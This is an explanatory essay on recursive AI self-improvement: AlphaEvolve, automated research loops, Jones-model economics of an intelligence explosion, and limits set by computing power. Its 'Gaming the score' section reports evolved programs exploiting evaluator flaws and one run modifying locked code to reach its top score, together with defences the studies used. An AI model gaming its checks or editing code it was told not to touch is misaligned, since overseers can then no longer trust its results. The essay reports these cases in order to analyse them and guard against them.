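When a machine in Google's data centres runs out of memory, its spare processors go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for deciding which machine should get each job. The formula did well in a simulator, then on recent workloads not used in the search, and finally in the data centres themselves, where it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity.

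Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the AlphaEvolve system had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. The system had also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Each of these problems had a number to improve. According to the original announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system is limited to problems whose solution is an algorithm that a machine can verify.

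### How a 23 per cent gain became 1 per cent

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. Training involves multiplying large matrices, which a kernel does by cutting them into tiles. AlphaEvolve looked for better rules for choosing tile sizes. The kernel became 23 per cent faster on average, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1 per cent.

The difference arises because the kernel accounts for only part of the training. If it takes a share *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the saving is

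*f* × (1 − 1/*s*)

With *s* = 1.23, the expression in brackets is about 0.187, so the kernel takes 18.7 per cent less time. For the whole run to get 1 per cent shorter, *f* must be about 0.01 / 0.187, or 5.3 per cent. By this rough estimate from rounded figures, even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5.3 per cent. A second speed-up of 23 per cent would save about 0.8 per cent, because the kernel now takes up less of the total. Halving the training time 1 per cent at a time would take 69 steps, most of which would have to come from other parts of the process.

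One per cent of an expensive training run is a lot of money. The saving in labour may matter more, since Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve did in days what had taken engineers several months. But faster training makes Gemini better at finding kernels only if Google uses the time or money it saved to build a better model.

### Gaming the score

An optimisation system searches for whatever scores highest, which may be a candidate that exploits a flaw in the scoring code. If one candidate in a thousand exploits such a flaw, a person who tries ten will probably not come across one, but a search through 2,000 has an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that in an evolving population, a single program with an inflated score can become the parent of most later programs, so that the rest of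 the search is wasted.

This reward hacking was easy to miss in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026). The task was to save memory by choosing which parts of a text a language model should keep. Two of the first four runs scored 95.6, the same as a model that keeps everything, because their programs kept everything and the evaluator didn't check how many items they returned. After the researchers fixed this, a later run got its top score by changing code that was supposed to be locked. They discarded that result and reported an earlier program.

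In a more extreme case, *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for a harness that writes secure code, which produced a perfect score on 30 tasks that turned out to be an artefact. Every program was recorded as working and every attack as blocked, while the original harness had scored 46.7 per cent on the same tasks. The paper concludes that security scores from the tasks used in a search are suspect, including its own.

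There are several defences. AIDE² graded its agents on private data, and their hacking rate fell. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models improve harnesses, lets the agent read the validation scores but not edit the scoring code. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering* has a second agent read each successful program and exclude suspected cheats, though this check is only as reliable as the second agent, which a program might also fool.

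People also often revise the evaluation function repeatedly, in a slower loop than the search it guides. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up of mathematical problems. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scores until the system produced valid solutions.

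### What 1,250 papers improve, and who checks

AlphaEvolve's reliance on an outside score is typical of the field. Chen and colleagues classify the papers in their July 2026 survey along two axes. The first is what the system improves.

| What improves | Papers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour in use | 393 | An agent revises its answers or its own harness |
| The model, through training | 340 | A model trains on solutions it generated |
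| The evaluator | 318 | A system develops better judges or tests |
| The research process | 139 | AlphaEvolve |

The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The second axis is who checks the improvement. In most of the papers, an automatic signal checks the changes and people audit the outcome. In the others, either a person reviews every change or the system generates, checks and applies changes with no human review.

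Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended self-improvement. A bounded system improves against a fixed external evaluator, and its gains level off. An open-ended system also changes the criteria or the process it uses to improve, with nothing fixed outside it. Nearly all the papers study bounded systems.

Chen and colleagues also rank evaluators by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they never accept a false proof. Tests and benchmarks, which are reliable but incomplete, come second. Trained judges, which are only as good as their own judgement, come third, and the model's confidence in its own answer comes last. They find that the systems with the best results use the most reliable evaluators, though they call this an observed pattern, not a measured law. Their collection is also very recent, with 74 per cent of the papers dating from 2026.

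The survey's clearest evidence that a loop needs grounding, meaning an outside signal, is an experiment called the Mirror Loop. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times without outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent over the loop. Adding one outside check at the third round raised that amount again. Another study in the survey found that instructions written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions written by language models gave no measurable benefit.

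More computation can substitute for a better signal, but it takes a lot. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 ways to use extra computation on each answer, including self-revision and debate between models. The best scored 7.1 points higher than ordinary step-by-step reasoning but used about 20 times the computation.

An accurate score can also stop being worth improving, a problem Chen and colleagues call "frame lock-in". A reward hack or a collapse leaves traces in the numbers the loop already records, but nothing inside the loop shows that it is now working on the wrong question. Asking a model to choose the question doesn't yet solve this. When twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals, they were consistently too optimistic about which were sound.

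### Training on its own output

A system that improves a model's weights can also fail if the model supplies its own training data. Models that train on their own output for several generations lose the rare patterns they had learned earlier, which is called model collapse.

Suppose a pattern appears in one text in a thousand, and each new model trains on 1,000 texts written by its predecessor. The chance that none of those texts contains the pattern is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the pattern is missing, the new model never learns it and can't pass it on. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain much rarer patterns.

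Chen and colleagues report a theoretical argument by Hector Zenil that a self-improving system degenerates whenever its share of outside information shrinks towards zero. Practical systems can avoid this by mixing in real data, or by keeping only the solutions that pass a test, which adds information the model did not have. Chen and colleagues conclude that purely closed loops degrade, that nobody needs to run one, and that nobody knows how little outside information would be enough.

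A good test doesn't guarantee stability either. In one study in the survey, a model trained on programming problems with a reliable pass-or-fail reward. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, despite standard methods meant to prevent this. Because the reward was reliable, the fault lay in the training rather than the evaluator.

### Models that grade themselves and set their own tasks

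The most direct way to depend less on an outside score is to let the model do the scoring. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the same model writes answers, judges them, and then trains on its judgements. Both its answers and its judging can improve from one round to the next. But a model that gets a question wrong is likely to misjudge its answer too. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis which found that such training rewards confident mistakes too much, so it reinforces the model's most confident errors the most.

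Other systems have the model set the tasks. In R-Zero, one copy of a model poses problems that another copy can barely solve, and both train on the results. Absolute Zero also starts from a base model and uses no human-written tasks. This approach is the closest language models have come to AlphaZero's self-play, and Chen and colleagues find that it works very well where a program can check the answers, as in theorem proving. In those cases, a checker outside the system still decides which answers are correct.

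Self-set tasks also tend to become less varied. The part that poses problems learns which ones earn a reward and keeps producing similar ones, until the part that solves them has little left to learn. One study found that self-play needs both a filter on what enters the training data and a reward tied to something real. If either fails, self-play normally collapses.

### Evaluators that improve too

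A fixed evaluator becomes less useful as the system outgrows it, so some researchers let the evaluator improve as well. CoSPlay, for example, has a model write both programs and their tests, and uses each to find errors in the other. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, with its check against known answers, is another example.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) explains why such a check has to stay separate. Its design for a robot agent includes a verifier that uses images and sensor readings to check, for instance, whether both ingredients are in the oven. Successful attempts become training data, so an agent that could influence the verifier would get its mistakes approved and then train on them. Any change to the verifier therefore has to pass a separate set of tests first.

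The most impressive case in the survey by Chen and colleagues is A-Evolve-Training. This system spent several weeks running the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model without human help. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its external results stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a reason to reject a candidate.

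This is a step towards a system that can find flaws in its own measure of success. But the system could detect the problem only because people had given it a second score to compare with the first.

Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, count a system as recursive only if it also changes the reward code, the tasks and the verifiers. They find that few systems make such changes.

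### Coding agents that change without a score

In November 2026, a group that includes Schmidhuber removed task scores from the loop. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that never tests a new agent on a programming task during evolution.

In each round, a language model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements. ELITE applies each one to a separate copy of that code. The model then compares the seven resulting programs and writes one new agent that combines their compatible ideas. In one case, it combined a change that let the agent read a command's full output with one that reported whether the command had failed.

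Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two Gödel machines selected agents by their results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software tasks. The final test reused those 60 tasks and added tasks from two other benchmarks, which were new to all three systems.

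| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task attempts while evolving | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |

ELITE did almost as well as the others on the tasks they had practised on, and better on the tasks that were new to all of them. The two systems that used scores gained over 26 points on the 60 tasks they had practised on and almost nothing elsewhere, so much of what they learned was probably specific to those tasks. A variant of ELITE that kept the highest-scoring of the seven programs showed the same pattern in a single run, reaching 91.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro but only 62.0 per cent on Polyglot. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell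 further behind on SWE-bench Pro but again did best on the other two benchmarks.

ELITE also improved an established human-designed agent. Ten rounds with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model raised that agent's score on SWE-bench Pro from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent. The gains on the other benchmarks were smaller.

Some outside control remains, because every new agent has to pass fixed checks that its code compiles, keeps the required interfaces and changes only permitted files. The combined agent's tools and main program must also run. These checks don't measure skill, but without them the average score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4 per cent, slightly below the starting agent's, and the scores on the other two benchmarks fell well below their starting levels.

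The other anchor is what the language model learned in training about good coding agents. That was enough to fix obvious weaknesses. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, the first accepted change raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0 to 81.7 per cent, and four more changes added only five points. Two of those four made the agent worse, but ELITE kept them because it had no score to reveal the loss.

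## Whether each gain makes the next one easier

In one run, ELITE got most of its gains from its first accepted change. Premise 3 requires gains that don't shrink like this. Good overlooked this problem when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Each machine in his series is a better designer than the one before, but it also faces harder problems, because its predecessors have already made the easier improvements. Progress speeds up only if the designers improve faster than the problems get harder.

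### The Jones model of research

Economists compare these two effects with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the rate at which research adds to it, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take A to be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

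The exponents λ and β stand for two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so λ is at most 1. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers make twice as much progress. The other exponent, β, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ / A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

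If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. With λ and β both equal to 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate, and a company would have to double its research staff to restore the earlier rate. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers.

Better technology can also help research indirectly, for example by providing better AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate the *total elasticity*, the percentage by which Ȧ rises through every route when A rises by 1 per cent. They multiply the elasticities along each route, then add the products. The outcome depends on whether the total is above or below 1.

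| Total elasticity | What happens to progress | Growth rate after A has risen tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | It fades | 37% lower |
| 1 | It stays steady | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | It accelerates by itself | 58% higher |

In the Jones model with a fixed human workforce, existing technology affects the production of new technology only directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β. Good's intelligence explosion therefore needs a second effect, strong enough to offset β.

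### If AI did all the research

Suppose that AI systems did all the research. The workforce would then be the number of AI researchers a company could run, which is its computing power K multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Putting L = K × A into the Jones model gives

Ȧ = δ × K^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With computing power fixed, the total elasticity is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Economists usually state this as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the "returns to research effort". Roughly, r is the number of times technology doubles in the long run when research effort doubles once.

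Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this argument in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) to make the case for an explosion in software alone. Their estimates from the history of software imply that progress would fade with a fixed workforce. But an automated workforce grows whenever its software becomes more efficient, and they argued that this growth could outweigh diminishing returns without any new chips. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guessed that there was about a 60 per cent chance of such an explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance of it compressing more than ten years into one.

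The best reason to take the argument seriously is that software research seems to have unusually high returns. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r in several fields, and *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, summarises the results. For the US economy as a whole, r was only about 0.25, and an earlier study had found 0.32. For the chess engine Stockfish, it was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the central estimates were above 1, but the differences from 1 were not statistically significant.

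Stockfish provides the best data, because its developers estimate how much each update improves its play. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes, which is an odd stand-in for researchers. For each of the other four kinds of software, they had just one figure for efficiency growth and measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. Some of the figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. An automated workforce grows when AI becomes cheaper to run, but the computer vision figure measures the cost of training a model.

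Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found higher values, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They still consider the evidence highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the Jones model may be the wrong one. They think experiments would be more useful than further estimates from historical data.

Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors, including Eth, Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, apply the same estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. They also estimate that once AI is as good as an expert and costs about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's present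 computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies employ now.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge other possible obstacles, such as tasks that are hard to automate or a shortage of data. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates. Better hardware may have allowed researchers to try more complex ideas, in which case software progress would slow if hardware stopped improving. AI systems doing research would also need computing power for their experiments, but the simple version of the argument counts only their thinking.

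### Copies, intelligence and the length of a round

Ord points out that models of this kind describe what he calls a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. If A measures only efficiency, raising A gives a company more or faster copies of the same researcher, but not smarter ones. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since those researchers could spend part of their time making AI more intelligent whenever that was a better use of it.

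Ord's main objection is to the claim that capability could go to infinity in finite time. The equations assume that every improvement starts helping research at once, but the improvement first has to go into a new system, which then has to do some research. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. Suppose capability starts at 2, in arbitrary units, and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If the growth is continuous, capability reaches infinity after six months. If each round instead takes a year and adds the square of the current level, capability goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, which is still faster than exponential growth but never reaches infinity.

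Ord proves that capability can reach infinity only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Larger gains in each round cannot make up for rounds of fixed length. Eth and Davidson consider AI that keeps shortening its own training, but do not suggest this could go on forever. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model after its main training.

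This rules out infinite ability, but a self-improving system could still be a seed for strong AI, because a seed only needs to reach general ability. It does affect how quickly the system could get there. Even with a total elasticity well above 1, the loop would take years if each round took a year.

### The loop that exists today

Eth and Davidson's argument is about a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, while people still do much of it. Their model has two loops:

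- The *self-feedback loop* runs from existing algorithms directly to new ones. This is the loop in the original Jones model.
- The *core loop* runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, and from more capable AI to further algorithms.

Let *s* be the elasticity of the self-feedback loop. The core loop has three steps: better algorithms raise capability (*c*), higher capability raises the effective amount of research (*u*), and more research produces new algorithms (*k*). Progress accelerates by itself if

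*s* + *k* × *u* × *c* > 1

Subtracting *s* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *s*, which is positive as long as the self-feedback loop can't sustain acceleration alone, gives a more useful form:

[*k* / (1 − *s*)] × *u* × *c* > 1

or, in words,

(return to research) × (research effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to algorithms) > 1

The first factor is r, which under steady growth equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency and effort to have each roughly tripled every year, so r is ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.

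For the last factor they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, a tenfold increase in training compute went with about 15 more points on the index. If better algorithms help as much as the compute they save, this makes the last factor about 6.5. (The figure depends on the scale of the index, but the scale cancels out when it is multiplied by the middle factor.)

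The middle factor therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by that much.

Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers whom Anthropic surveyed for a 2026 model release reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points gives

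ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09 per point

and the strength of the whole loop is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56.

A loop with a strength of 0.56 still more than doubles the effect of hiring. Suppose a company hires enough extra staff to raise algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent in the long run. The more efficient algorithms improve the AI, which adds another 0.56 per cent, then 0.32 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. But each addition is smaller than the last, and progress still depends on the company adding staff or computing power.

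In the future that Eth and Davidson describe, AI would do all the research and thinking would be the only input. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency would then provide 1 per cent more researchers, and the last two factors together would equal 1, compared with 0.56 now. With a return to research of about 1, the loop would be at the threshold, so it would matter a great deal whether r was really 0.83 or 1.2.

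### How far the estimate could be wrong

In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of its authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose". (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.) They are least certain about the link from capability to algorithmic progress, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Changing one assumption at a time in their formula shows why.

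| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
| --- | --- |
| Original calibration | 0.56 |
| AI made engineers twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, which is a third of research spending | 0.19 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |
| The first 8 of the 16 points raised productivity by only 10%, and the last 8 did the rest | 1.05 |

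The loop is probably weaker than the fourfold gain suggests. That figure is probably too high because it comes from engineers' own estimates. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merge to argue that the true figure is plausibly above two. Even a correct figure for engineers would overstate the gain for research as a whole, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models.

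The estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows could be too high or too low. Published estimates for leading models range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on whether they cover only a model's initial training or the whole process. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that much of the progress may have come from better data. Research effort is easier to count, but it may now be growing faster than threefold a year because companies are using far more AI in their own research. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, the return to research is below 1.

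The figure of 6.5 is more likely to be too high than too low. It is based on the assumption that better algorithms are as good as more computing power, but some of the biggest algorithmic gains have appeared only in very large training runs. If computing power stayed fixed, such algorithms would add less capability than assumed.

Averaging over all 16 points, however, understates the loop's current strength if the gain per point has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues think it has, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If most of the gain came with the latest models, the loop could already be close to the threshold even though its average strength since early 2025 is well below it.

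A second method doesn't use surveys. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1 per cent increase in any input raises research effort by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of the budget. Older estimates suggest that one more point on the index has about the same effect as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the model. On those estimates, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers for the middle factor to reach 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues think the present share is probably still low, which fits their conclusion that the loop is below the threshold. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

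Chan and colleagues also conclude that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold and that newer systems are probably approaching it, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not independent support. The evidence suggests that AI speeds up AI research and that the effect is growing, but the numbers are too rough to show how far the loop is from sustaining itself.

The calibration also leaves out feedback through revenue. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. A core loop slightly below the threshold could therefore be part of a larger loop above it. Cunningham and colleagues set these economic loops aside partly because they are slower.

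### Spurts that run out

A loop that is above the threshold today could later fall below it, because elasticities change. AI will probably improve some parts of AI development much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts".

Suppose that training a model has two stages, each using 50 units of computing, and that AI can improve only the second. Making the second stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it only to 50.5. Progress on the second stage hasn't slowed, but it now barely reduces the total. The same limit applied to AlphaEvolve's faster kernel. To get past it, AI has to improve the first stage as well.

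Some algorithms also have limited room to improve. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much further.

Self-improvement is most likely to speed up work where checking a change takes little compute, such as running a trained model more efficiently or improving its prompts and harness. Testing a new model architecture takes far more compute, because a change that works in a small model may fail in a large one. A company could therefore see rapid gains in the areas that are easy to test and mistake them for the start of an intelligence explosion.

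### Low apples and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a related reason why gains might fade. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while an AI agent can reach only a share λ near the bottom (this λ has nothing to do with the one in the Jones model). If a company spends *x*ₕ on people and *x*ₐ on agents, and they find the apples within their reach at rates *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ, the share of apples left is

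λ × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ) × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

The first term covers the low apples, which both the agent and people can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. Suppose the agent can reach 40 per cent of the apples. For every $1,000 spent, it picks about 5 per cent of the apples still within its reach, while people pick about 1 per cent of all the apples that remain.

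| Spending | Apples left by the agent alone | Apples left by people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20,000 | 75% | 82% |
| $50,000 | 63% | 61% |
| $100,000 | 60% | 37% |
| $200,000 | 60% | 14% |

The agent is ahead at first and then gets stuck at 60 per cent, however much the company spends. With these numbers, the company does best to spend about the first $20,000 on the agent and the rest on people. A second agent of the same kind would add very little, because it can reach only the apples the first has already picked. Each new generation of AI therefore brings a jump in progress but not a lasting increase in speed. In the Jones model, by contrast, an improvement has the same effect on later research whether it was shallow or deep.

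The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is consistent with this. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One of the deeper contributions from people, a new optimiser called Muon, reduced the time by 21 per cent, and developers now also use it to train large AI models. Two contributions made with AI saved only about 1 per cent each, by replacing slow code with faster library calls and by combining two operations on the graphics chip. Separately, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a similar program over two days. About 20 worked, and together they shortened training by around 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but most were adjustments to settings and none was a new idea.

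These results show how high agents could reach in early 2026, and agents built on stronger AI models can reach higher. Cunningham and Shetty's model also leaves out two effects. A discovery by a person often creates new low apples, as when a new architecture needs tuning, and agents help people work faster as well as picking apples themselves. The model therefore probably exaggerates how soon progress stalls.

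They also describe a version in which the robot eats the apples and grows taller, which turns the model into one of self-improvement. Progress then sustains itself if

(apples per centimetre at the robot's present height) × (centimetres it grows per apple) > 1

Suppose the robot grows 3 centimetres for each apple. If there is an apple every 2 centimetres, each centimetre of growth brings half an apple within reach, which makes the robot grow another 1.5 centimetres, so its growth speeds up. If there is an apple every 4 centimetres, each centimetre leads to 0.75 more, and the growth slows to a stop. One tree could have both kinds of stretch. People could get the robot through a sparse stretch by feeding it apples from higher up, but its progress there would depend on them.

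## Computing power as a limit

Cunningham and Shetty's robot needs only apples, but AI research needs computers, and a self-improving system could run short of computing power in several ways. It might need more than anyone has before it becomes general. It might think of ideas faster than it can test them. Its best ideas might work only in training runs larger than its computing power allows. Premise 4 is that none of these shortages stops the process.

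### How much computation a mind needs

Forecasters first looked for a minimum by studying the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second

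*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. The figure is 100,000 times the billion or so needed to match the retina, because the brain is about that many times as large. The best supercomputers of the time managed a few trillion and cost tens of millions of dollars. The paper predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

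For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer. He gave most weight to estimates of what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks. On that basis, he considered 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. These estimates assume the right software, which he warned may be very hard to create.

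These are no longer large numbers. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit of AI computing, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and Epoch AI says it usually rents for about $2 an hour. But Carlsmith also pointed out that training a system takes far more computation than running it. One image classifier needed about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and a billion times as many to train.

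Training runs are therefore the better comparison. The largest training run known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. The table compares this with the number of operations a brain would perform in its first 30 years.

| Operations a second in a brain | Operations in 30 years | Grok 4's training, in 30-year lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 9.5 × 10²¹ | about 53,000 |
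| 10¹⁵ | 9.5 × 10²³ | about 530 |
| 10¹⁷ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | about 5 |
| 10²¹ | 9.5 × 10²⁹ | about 1/1,900 |

Today's largest training runs fall short of only the last figure, which Carlsmith thought unlikely to be necessary. The comparison favors the machines, because people learn from much less data than language models do and start with a brain that evolution has already shaped. Still, it is hard to argue that the leading companies lack the minimum hardware needed. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027. If such systems fall short of general ability, the cause is more likely to be software or training than hardware.

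Small projects can also get past a computing threshold by using models that others have already trained, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with existing language models. A seed that started from nothing and relied on universal search would still need more computation than anyone could ever supply.

### Ten times the researchers on the same machines

Suppose a company replaces its 1,000 researchers with AI systems that do the work of 10,000, but buys no more machines for experiments. Most of the extra thinking is useful if the AI systems can work out by reasoning what the human researchers had to test. But if every idea needs a test and the machines were already busy, most of the ideas wait in a queue.

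Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can readily make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it can't. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures this. A common formula, here with equal weights, is

research effort = [½ × (computing)^ρ + ½ × (researchers)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of the product of computing power and the number of researchers. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when only the number of researchers increases.

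| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With ten times the researchers, a σ of 0.83 gives nearly the same result as a σ of 1, and the two differ noticeably only when researchers become extremely plentiful. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) includes the extreme case. At a σ of 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Progress therefore could not accelerate without limit, but a decade of research at today's pace would fit into four months, which might be plenty for a seed.

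### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Their basic equation is

ln(research computing per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

If the price of computing halves relative to wages, a company with a σ of 2 will use four times as much computing per employee, while a company with a σ of 0 will use the same amount as before.

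The estimate uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job sites, and the price of computing from rental prices for the chips each company probably used. The basic equation gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that computing and researchers are good substitutes.

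But researchers may learn little about a large model by testing a small one, so they may need experiments close to the size of the leading models. Whitfill and Wu's other version measures the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research computing divided by the computing it uses for training. It gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

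The same history can support both answers because, relative to wages, computing became much cheaper while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive as models grew. Meanwhile, companies spent a rising share of their budgets on machines. That suggests machines and labor are substitutes if the relevant price is that of computing, which fell, but complements if it is that of an experiment, which rose.

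The answer strongly affects whether progress on fixed hardware can run away. Whitfill and Wu give the following conditions in terms of r, the return to research.

| σ | What runaway progress requires |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × (1 − computing's share of research spending) above 1 |
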